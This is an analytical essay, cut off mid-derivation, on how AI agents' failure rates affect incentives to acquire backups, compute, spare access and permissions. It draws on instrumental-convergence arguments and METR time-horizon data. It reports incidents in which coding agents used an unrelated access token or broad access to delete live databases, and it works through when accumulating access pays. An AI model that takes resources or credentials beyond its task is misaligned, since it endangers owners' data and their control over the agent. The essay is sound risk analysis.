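# Acquiring resources to reduce the risk of failure: when unreliability encourages AI agents to accumulate

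## How an agent's unreliability can discourage early investment

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last until it finishes or fails. AI safety researchers have long asked whether such agents will gather money, computing power or access to other systems beyond what their tasks plainly require. The answer depends partly on how reliable the agents are. An agent that often breaks down partway through a task has little reason to spend effort on resources that become useful only later, because it may not last long enough to use them. But it may have more use than a reliable agent would for resources that make a breakdown less likely, such as a spare copy of its work.

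### Agents, training and useful subgoals

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the research organisation METR, reports how capable AI agents are and describes how they work. METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and manages the loop of actions, and launches six independent runs on each task. In each run, the agent works through many steps, each of which is one turn of the loop, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process.

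Developers train agents on attempts much like these. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an automatic check scores the final result (for example, whether a program passes its tests), and the agent is rewarded for that result, not for individual steps. Actions from rewarded attempts then become more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can easily verify a correct answer. The reward is a crude measure of early steps. If an agent spends its first twenty steps on something useful but makes a fatal error at step 150, the useful steps get no credit because the attempt receives no reward.

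Researchers predicted that AI agents would gather resources before such agents existed. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources, whatever their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, more computing power and money would help both a system built to compute digits of pi and one built to count grains of sand. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, for instance, but nobody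 would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal lies some way in the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often do more for that goal later if it still exists. Similarly, anything an agent acquires now for later use will help it only if it is still running to use it, so the value of acquiring things early depends on the agent's reliability. Bostrom was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, but this condition matters a good deal for present agents because they fail at many long tasks.

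### The hazard rate

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with failure over time, has a standard measure of this. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that a given step ends the attempt in failure, if it has not failed already. When h is the same at every step and the steps are independent, an agent gets through one step with probability 1 − h, through two with (1 − h)², and through T steps with probability

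(1 − h)^T ≈ e^(−hT).

The approximation holds for small h, because the natural logarithm of 1 − h is then close to −h. An agent has an even chance of lasting 69 steps at h = 1%, and 693 steps at h = 0.1%. Because the hazard is constant, an agent that has survived 500 steps is exactly as likely to survive the next 69 as an agent that has just started.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly like this, each with its own half-life, like a radioactive isotope. The data came from Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, who had tested AI models on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. They measured a task's length by how long humans took to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and they found that the horizon of the best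 models was doubling every seven months.

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon is the half-life, measured in minutes of human work, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. Across the six agents that Ord plotted, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

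Ord's tentative explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, failure at any one of them means failing the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The human results fitted this explanation less well. People in the study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 0.4% (Ord's paper gives 6%, which is the figure for six hours). The actual rate was above 20%.

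In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard for the agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull distribution. The chance of surviving to length t is then

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k).

λ sets the overall level of the hazard and k sets its shape. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula becomes exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does in ageing, and if k is below 1, it falls. The estimated k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most agents clustered around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Newer models improved through a lower λ, while k hardly changed over the years.

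So agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With a constant hazard, an agent's 99% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) is about 1/70 of its 50% horizon. With k = 0.6, it is less than 1/1,000. Ord acknowledges that the data cannot settle the matter. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer.

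The decline may not mean that the hazard falls during any single task. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that some tasks are probably harder than others per minute of work. Pooling tasks with different constant hazards makes the combined curve flatten as though the hazard were falling, even if it is constant within each task. METR's results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore depended on which task it had rather than on bad luck at individual steps.

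### Measured horizons

Horizons have grown much longer and harder to measure since Ord's first paper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them are guesses. If the hazard were constant, a 12-hour horizon would mean a 5.6% chance of failure per hour of human work, and the interval would imply a range of 1% to 12%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, had about a 50% chance.

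In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, noting that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Figures for the strongest current models therefore rest on extrapolation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's site, cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours derived from Anthropic's own capability index.

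The essay criticizes such numbers. It argues that, according to internal company data, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The essay's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because it allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for the same success rate. Benchmark tasks are tidy and can be scored by a program, while daily research work is messier, so an agent's hazard rate on the job may be far higher than its horizon suggests.

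Two statistical checks add to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-fitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans thirty minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two. If so, longer tasks in that range carry almost no extra risk of failure, which we would not expect from either a constant hazard or a smoothly declining one.

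These figures cannot be used to infer a hazard rate per step. METR stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents typically take fewer actions than people do. The rates of 1% and 0.1% per step in the following examples, and the results calculated from them, are illustrative.

### The discount argument

An agent could pause a task to acquire something of lasting use, for example by writing a general-purpose tool or applying for an account with more computing power. The argument that unreliability discourages this has four premises.

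1. Acquiring the resource costs steps now, which the agent could have spent on the task.
2. The benefit arrives only after a further D steps.
3. At each of those steps the attempt may fail, with probability h, and a failed attempt collects nothing.
4. Acquiring the resource leaves h unchanged.

A benefit of size B is therefore worth only B(1 − h)^D at the moment of choice. The unreliability discount is the value a delayed benefit loses because the agent may fail before receiving it. Economists discount a person's savings for the chance of an early death in much the same way.

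If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step (h = 1%), it reaches a benefit 200 steps away with probability 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The benefit must then be about 7.5 times as large as an immediate reward to be worth as much to the agent. If h is 0.1%, the probability rises to 0.82 and the benefit needs to be only about 1.2 times as large, so an investment with a modest return can be worthwhile.

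Outcome-based training can produce this discount without the agent calculating it, because training rewards the investment much less often when the agent is unreliable. If an agent makes the investment in 100 training attempts, about 13 of them last long enough for the benefit to appear at h = 1%, compared with about 82 at h = 0.1%.

Acquiring resources has a second disadvantage that the first premise obscures, because each step the agent spends on it is another chance to fail. Ten extra steps reduce the probability of finishing by almost a tenth when h = 1%, and by about a hundredth when h = 0.1%.

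How much weight the argument can bear depends on what the agent gives up by investing. The full 200-step discount applies only if the alternative pays sooner. In a single task with one reward at the end, it does not. Say the task takes T steps and earns R, or earns a larger reward R′ if the agent first spends c steps on a resource. Investing is worthwhile when

R′(1 − h)^(T + c) > R(1 − h)^T, that is, when R′/R > (1 − h)^(−c).

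The length of the task, T, does not affect the comparison, because the agent must survive those T steps to earn anything, whether or not it invests. Only the c extra steps count against the investment. With c = 10, the resource must raise the final reward by 11% at h = 1%, or by 1% at h = 0.1%, to justify the investment. Both thresholds are far below a factor of 7.5.

The discount argument is therefore weak when an agent picks up a tool to do its present task better, but strong when the agent would have to give up or risk a reward it could get soon for something much further off. The strong case includes an agent that neglects its current assignment to build up resources for later ones. It also includes an agent with some long-range aim of its own, which Omohundro and Bostrom worried about most.

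### What a declining hazard changes

A constant h makes the discount the same at every point in a run. With a falling hazard the discount depends on when the agent invests and on how far off the benefit lies. Give an agent the same half-life of 69 steps as before, but a Weibull shape of 0.6:

| | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the first 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.80 |
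| Chance of surviving the first 200 steps | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Chance of surviving 200 more, after surviving 100 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Chance of surviving 200 more, after surviving 500 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

At the outset, a benefit 200 steps away now has to be 3.7 times as large as an immediate reward, down from 7.5 times under the constant hazard, while a benefit ten steps away is discounted more heavily than before. The change is larger later in the run. An agent that has survived 500 steps has a 0.60 probability of surviving 200 more, so the argument against investing is much weaker for that agent. The argument now applies mainly to investing early. The agent does better to get through the dangerous opening first and acquire resources afterwards, provided enough work remains for them to be useful.

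That advice changes if the decline comes only from pooling easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per step and half have a constant hazard of 0.1%, and the agent cannot tell which kind it has. It survives the first 200 steps with probability 0.48. If it survives, the task is probably an easy one, so its chance of surviving another 200 rises to 0.72, even though the task's hazard has not changed. An agent that could recognise an easy task at the start would have no reason to wait, since its chance of reaching the benefit would be 0.82 from the first step. Waiting would not help on a hard task, because the chance would stay at 0.13 however long the agent had survived. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that pooling accounts for at least part of the measured decline.

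Both versions keep the fourth premise, that the resource leaves the hazard unchanged. Much depends on this premise. Halving a constant hazard of 1% per step, for example, would raise the chance of lasting 200 steps from 0.13 to 0.37. Dividing a constant hazard by some factor multiplies every time horizon by the same factor. In the May 2025 version of the half-life paper, on the website of the research group Forethought, Ord mistakenly extends this rule to survival curves of any shape. The gain is larger when the hazard falls during a task. With k = 0.6, halving the hazard at every step makes each horizon about 3.2 times as long.

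The objection to the discount argument is that some acquisitions lower the failure rate h itself. Backups can do this, as can extra computing power used to run a task several times and take a vote among the results. A lower h makes every later reward more likely to arrive, so an agent with a high failure rate may have more reason to acquire such resources than a reliable agent has.

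## What backups, compute, permissions and spare access do to the failure rate

Defensive acquisition means obtaining resources or access to lower the chance of failing at a task. Backups, computing power, permissions and spare ways into a system can all do this, but they help with different failures. A backup helps an agent that has overwritten the wrong file, but not one that cannot log in to a website it needs. Wider permissions might solve the login problem, but would also let the agent overwrite more files.

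### Prevention and damage limitation

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of spending money on a risk besides buying insurance. Spending can make a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does, or make it smaller when it happens, as a sprinkler system does. Economists call the first self-protection, or prevention in plainer terms, and the second self-insurance, or damage limitation.

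Say an attempt fails with probability q, earns R if it succeeds, and leaves something worth L if it fails. Its expected value is

(1 − q)R + qL.

Prevention lowers q, the probability of failure, and damage limitation raises L, the payoff when the agent fails. Raising L by one unit increases the expected payoff by q, so an agent that fails half the time gains five times as much from it as an agent that fails a tenth of the time. Lowering q by a small amount δ increases the expected payoff by δ(R − L), where R is the payoff from success. This gain shrinks as L grows, because an agent that can already rescue most of its work loses less by failing.

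The same resource can count as preventing failure or as limiting damage, depending on which failure is meant. If an agent deletes its own code and restores a copy, the copy did not prevent the deletion, but it allowed the attempt to continue. The hazard rate counts only attempts that end in failure, so the copy lowers it. If the agent crashes and leaves a half-finished draft that a user can still read, the draft limits the damage from both the crash and the failed attempt but does not change the hazard rate.

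### Backups and checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work to which an agent can return after an error. Suppose an agent has to get through 1,000 steps, and an error at any step sends it back to its last checkpoint, or to the beginning if it has none. With hazard h per step, getting through c steps in a row takes on average

((1 − h)^(−c) − 1)/h

steps, including the ones the agent has to repeat. For the whole task, the expected totals are:

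| | h = 1% | h = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 2.3 million steps | 1,720 steps |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 1,732 steps | 1,052 steps |
| A checkpoint every 10 steps | 1,057 steps | 1,006 steps |

Saving every 100 steps cuts the unreliable agent's work more than a thousandfold, and the reliable agent's by about 40%. The unreliable agent also has more reason to save often, because it fails more. Going from every 100 steps to every 10 takes 90 extra saves, which spare the unreliable agent 675 steps and the reliable one fewer than 50. If each save takes one step, only the unreliable agent should make the extra saves.

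The calculation assumes that the agent notices every error at once and can undo it. But some errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, cannot be undone. Agents also miss errors, and the evidence on this is discouraging, at least for small models. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, work through two benchmarks of long tool-using tasks, and had a stronger model mark every mistake and every later correction. About 84% of the attempts contained at least one error. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the attempts that contained any. On the harder benchmark, τ²-Bench, it corrected every error in 3.4% of such attempts.

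If an agent notices a share d of its fatal errors and can undo them all, its hazard falls from h to h(1 − d). With d at 19%, a perfect backup would lower a 1% hazard only to about 0.81%. A recovery rate can be lower than a detection rate, since an agent may notice an error but fail to repair it, and the strongest current models probably do better than Qwen3-8B. Still, an agent that rarely notices its mistakes benefits little from a backup unless it can also check its work, for example by running tests after each change.

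Li and Cai propose a training method that supplies this missing signal from outside. It saves snapshots of the environment while the agent works, finds points where an attempt went worse than a similar one or began to loop, restores the snapshot, and inserts a hint written by a stronger model. The agent then continues from that point, and the training rewards it if the new outcome is better than the old one. Average performance improved on both benchmarks. During training, the trainers' software, not the agent, stored the backups and controlled when they were used.

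### Compute and the accuracy of each step

More computing power lets an agent reason for longer before each step, or take the same step several times and compare the answers. Both can raise the accuracy of individual steps, and small gains there add up over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s, if each step is right with probability p and the model never recovers from an error:

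H = ln s / ln p.

They also calculate how H, the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time, changes with per-step accuracy p. When p is close to 1, raising it by an amount Δp that is small compared with 1 − p adds about Δp × ln 2/(1 − p)² steps to H. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90%, about eight steps at 99%, and about 350 at 99.8%.

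A fixed improvement in accuracy helps an already accurate agent far more, which counts against the idea that unreliable agents have the most to gain. But if a resource removes a fixed share of errors, the more accurate agent no longer has this advantage, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that any fairly accurate agent can feasibly complete.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models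 made more mistakes on later ones, and larger models were just as prone to this. This rising error rate contrasts with METR's time-horizon data, which suggest a falling hazard.

Extra reasoning made models much more reliable. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not thrown off by their earlier mistakes. When it reasoned first, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, while even very large models that had to answer directly could not add more than six.

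These results give a second reason to keep checkpoints. An agent that goes back to a clean copy of its work can also drop its record of the steps that went wrong, and for models without this training, that record causes further errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns had a similar effect and let it keep going for longer.

### Voting

The most striking example of using compute to reduce failures is a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. MAKER handles each move in the same way.

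1. It gives a fresh copy of the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and nothing else.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER throws the answer away if it is very long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

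How likely is the right answer to win? In the worst case it has probability p on each vote, and a single rival has probability 1 − p. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one, we get a run that ends with the rival k ahead. The original run contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. The ratio is the same for every such pair, so it must also be the odds that the right answer wins. Its probability of winning is therefore

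1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99% accuracy, each vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by 99. A lead of three leaves about one wrong step in a million, which gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. A lead of four leaves about one in 100 million and raises that chance to 99%, so four is the smallest lead that would meet a 90% target. A lead of seven gives the same 99% chance over a trillion steps. A lead of four takes a little over four votes per step on average, so about four times the compute reduces the hazard rate per step by a factor of nearly a million.

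The required lead, k, grows so slowly because each extra vote in the lead divides the expected number of wrong steps by p/(1 − p). A task of s steps has about s((1 − p)/p)^k expected wrong steps, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of s to keep that number constant. At 99% accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long with about the same expected number of wrong steps.

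Less accurate models need more votes. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of a single answer | Required lead | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

Below 50% accuracy, a larger lead only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The amount of extra compute an agent can usefully spend this way therefore rises as its accuracy falls, steeply as it nears 50%, and then drops to zero.

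In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini, whose shorter answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system completed every move correctly.

The result depends on several conditions that most work does not meet. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no step required a new idea. The task could also be split into single moves whose answers a program could compare exactly. Voting on longer pieces is much less efficient, because two attempts at a long piece rarely match. By the paper's formula, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy would take about 11,000 times as much compute as voting on single moves.

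The formula also treats votes as independent, which they nearly were. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, until the filter for long and misformatted answers removed some of these cases. One step took 18 votes. In sample answers for that step, two wrong candidates proposed the same illegal move because both mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. If the model had made that mistake more than half the time, adding votes would not have prevented the run from failing. With an average of one such step per million, a million-step task would succeed only about 37% of the time.

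Sinha and colleagues found voting much less effective. They had Gemma3 12B, a Google model, vote on each turn of the running total, using as many tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as it would have used for written-out reasoning. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, far less than reasoning did. One likely explanation is that every vote came from the same conversation, which contained the same earlier mistakes, whereas each copy in MAKER sees only the current position. Also, when a turn involved adding two numbers, the model was usually wrong if it answered without reasoning, so the correct answer did not have a majority of the votes.

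### Spare routes and common causes

An agent that depends on one website, account or server fails when that route fails. If it has n independent routes that each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p^n. With a 10% failure rate per route, two routes both fail 1% of the time, and three all fail 0.1% of the time. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes an account of a classic proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that the chance of failure falls exponentially as a system gains redundant parts. The account also warns that the cost may be prohibitive.

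It is hard to make backups fully independent. Three accounts with the same cloud provider all go down in the same outage, and if one credit card pays for them, they all lapse when it expires. Engineers call a single fault that disables several backups a common-cause failure. Suppose that a shared fault takes out every route 1% of the time, and that otherwise each route fails independently 9% of the time. A single route still fails about 10% of the time. But two routes fail together 1.8% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if all failures were independent, and three fail together 1.07% of the time rather than 0.1%. Adding more routes makes almost no difference, because the shared fault keeps the failure rate from falling below 1%.

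In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 airliner burst in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps and fluid. Engineers had regarded a triple failure as impossible. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reviewed the literature on safety systems and concluded that shared faults are difficult to estimate in advance. An agent or developer that multiplies failure rates together, as if they were independent, will usually think the agent's spare routes are safer than they are. The second route is normally the most valuable, and it is worth more if it belongs to a different company than if it is a copy of the first.

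### Permissions

An agent without permission to install a program, read a folder or change a setting may be unable to finish its task. Wider permissions lower the hazard rate by removing these obstacles, but they also let a mistake do more harm. Computer security's standard answer to this conflict is the principle of least privilege, under which an agent should use only the access its task needs.

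An incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, shows what can happen otherwise. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed the holder to delete anything in the account.

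The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but the volume held the company's live database. The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so a single command deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, and customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed.

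In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token covered the whole account and that the command took effect immediately and could not be undone. The same deletion on Railway's website could be cancelled within 48 hours. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to a single environment or kind of operation. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it eventually recovered all the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the one the agent used.

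For the agent, the token was an extra resource that got it past a blocked step. But it also gave the data and the backups a common cause of failure, since anyone holding it could destroy both. The copies that survived were ones the agent couldn't delete, so a backup's independence depends on the agent's permissions. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case involving the engineer Alexey Grigorev. A setup mistake on a new laptop led Anthropic's Claude Code to erase a live website and its database, and Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

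Destructive errors, unlike blocked steps, can also harm the agent's owner without making the task fail. Suppose a broad permission removes a 5% chance of getting stuck and adds a 0.1% chance of destroying a database. The task's success rate rises by about five percentage points, so an agent judged only on the task has good reason to want the permission. But if the database is worth as much as 100 such tasks, the expected damage is a tenth of a task's value, about twice the gain, and the owner has good reason to refuse. The hazard rate leaves out this damage because it measures only whether the attempt fails.

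### When redundancy causes the accident

Backups and spare parts can also cause failures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

Sagan described three ways that adding backups can make a system less safe. An added component can bring down the whole system, as a guard who secretly works for terrorists could. People may also shirk when they know somebody else is on duty. And an organisation that feels protected may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested these ideas in a computer simulation where managers hire guards until a site seems safe enough. When the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed, security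 rose at first and then fell before reaching its target, because every new guard was another possible infiltrator and each guard received less supervision. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not reverse the gains by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators.

A simulation can show only that the mechanism is possible, and its results depend on its assumptions about supervision. Ghaffarzadegan mentions one critic who thought Sagan's emphasis overstated the dangers of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is a mistake to assume guards do not affect one another, and thought the point applied to almost any job where safety depends on the number of people assigned to it.

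The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* gives a mechanical example, a nuclear reactor whose builders had added zirconium liners as a precaution against a meltdown. In 1966 the liners blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted.

For an AI agent, spare access is probably where this matters most. Every additional credential is one more thing that the agent can misuse or an attacker can steal. Suppose each route fails independently 10% of the time, as before, and also carries a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that ends the task. With n routes, the total chance of failure is roughly 0.1^n + 0.001n:

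| Number of routes | All routes fail | A route causes a disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.50% |

An agent that wanted only to finish its task would stop at three routes. Each added route reduces the chance that all of them fail by less than the one before, but brings the same risk. So even pure self-interest justifies only a limited amount of defensive acquisition, and that limit can be quite low.

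Sagan's other two mechanisms, shirking and overcompensation, concern people. It is unclear whether copies of a model checking each other's work would shirk as guards do, but overcompensation could well affect the people who run agents. Someone who believes that good backups exist may give an agent broader access than they otherwise would, and learn too late where those backups are stored.

### Reducible and irreducible risk

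Some of an agent's failures would happen whatever resources it had. Its hazard rate therefore has a reducible part, which extra resources can lower, and an irreducible part, which they cannot. Take an agent with a hazard of 1% per step, of which 0.2 percentage points are irreducible. Perfect protection against everything else would lengthen the run it has an even chance of surviving from 69 steps to about 346, and nothing it could acquire would take it further. A second agent with the same 1% hazard, all of it irreducible, would gain nothing at all. The resources differ in which failures they reach:

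| Resource | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and backups | Errors that the agent notices and can undo | Unnoticed errors; payments and messages already sent | Loss of good work when the agent restores an old copy |
| Compute for longer reasoning | Slips in carrying out a known plan | Missing information | Long, confused answers |
| Compute for voting | Random errors, if the right answer is the most common | Mistakes that most votes share | Near-certain error where a wrong answer is the most common |
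| Spare routes | Outages and refusals on one route | Faults common to all routes | Misuse or theft of additional credentials |
| Permissions | Blocked steps | Errors of judgement | Destructive errors with a wider reach |

GPT-5 failed a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours on every attempt, so repeating or voting would not have helped with those. Its results on some other tasks were mixed. If it had an even chance of succeeding at such a task on each attempt, six independent attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time, though it would still need a way to tell which attempt had succeeded.

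## When lowering the failure rate is worth its cost

An agent can fail at any step, including the steps it spends getting a backup or a second login. Such protection is worth getting only if it removes more risk than the agent takes on while getting it. How unreliable the agent is doesn't change the result of this comparison if it is rewarded only for finishing, but it does matter if the agent is rewarded at every step. The derivations that follow are original, and their numbers are illustrative. The nearest published models come from the economics of fisheries and forests.

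### Reward on completion

Take a task of T steps with the constant hazard h of Ord's half-life model. Before starting, the agent can spend c extra steps on a resource that cuts the hazard by a fraction r for the rest of the attempt. If it skips the resource, its chance of success is about

e^(−hT).

If it acquires the resource, it must survive c steps at the full hazard and then T steps at the reduced hazard, h(1 − r). Its chance of success becomes about

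e^(−hc) × e^(−h(1 − r)T) = e^(−hT) × e^(h(rT − c)).

The final factor is above 1 when c is smaller than rT and below 1 when c is larger, so the resource raises the chance of success exactly when acquiring it takes fewer than rT steps. This condition does not depend on the hazard rate, which affects only how much the agent gains or loses.

Suppose the resource takes 20 steps to acquire and halves the hazard over a task of 200 steps (c = 20, r = 0.5, T = 200). Acquiring it adds 20 steps of risk but halves the risk of the 200-step task, which is equivalent to removing 100 steps. A higher hazard increases the added risk and the removed risk by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether the resource is worth acquiring.

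The full unreliability discount does not apply here, because this task offers no earlier reward. An agent that fails on its 15th step loses everything, whether it was setting up a backup or had skipped the backup and gone straight to work.

The size of the gain does depend on the hazard:

| Hazard per step | Success without the resource | Success with it | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
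| 0.64% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.000035 | 0.0023 | 0.002 | 65 |

Using these exact probabilities moves the break-even point slightly. At a hazard of 5%, the agent breaks even at 101 steps rather than 100.

The less reliable an agent is, the more the resource multiplies its chance of success, without limit. This ratio matters if a user can restart the task until it succeeds. At a 5% hazard, the resource cuts the average number of attempts from about 28,500 to about 440. For an agent with a single attempt, what matters is the absolute gain in its chance of success, which peaks at a hazard of ln(T/((1 − r)T + c))/(rT − c), or about 0.64% here. The gain is small for a very reliable agent, because it has few failures to prevent, and for a very unreliable one, because it will probably fail even with the resource.

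This matters whenever acquiring the resource takes more than steps, such as a fee. Suppose the fee is a tenth of the reward for the task. The agent should pay only if the resource raises its chance of success by more than ten percentage points, which happens at hazards between about 0.16% and 1.7% per step. Without the resource, an agent would succeed 72% of the time at the lower hazard and 3.5% of the time at the higher one. If the fee is more than 19% of the reward, the agent should not pay it at any hazard.

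### If the hazard is not constant

A real agent's hazard may not be constant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting model but not an established law. The findings it reviews suggest that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons nobody can yet reliably predict. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), time-horizon curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, and researchers need repeated runs of the same task to find out.

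The break-even rule survives some of these doubts. If the hazard follows a Weibull curve, in which it can fall as the run goes on, the resource is worthwhile when

rc^k + (1 − r)(T + c)^k < T^k.

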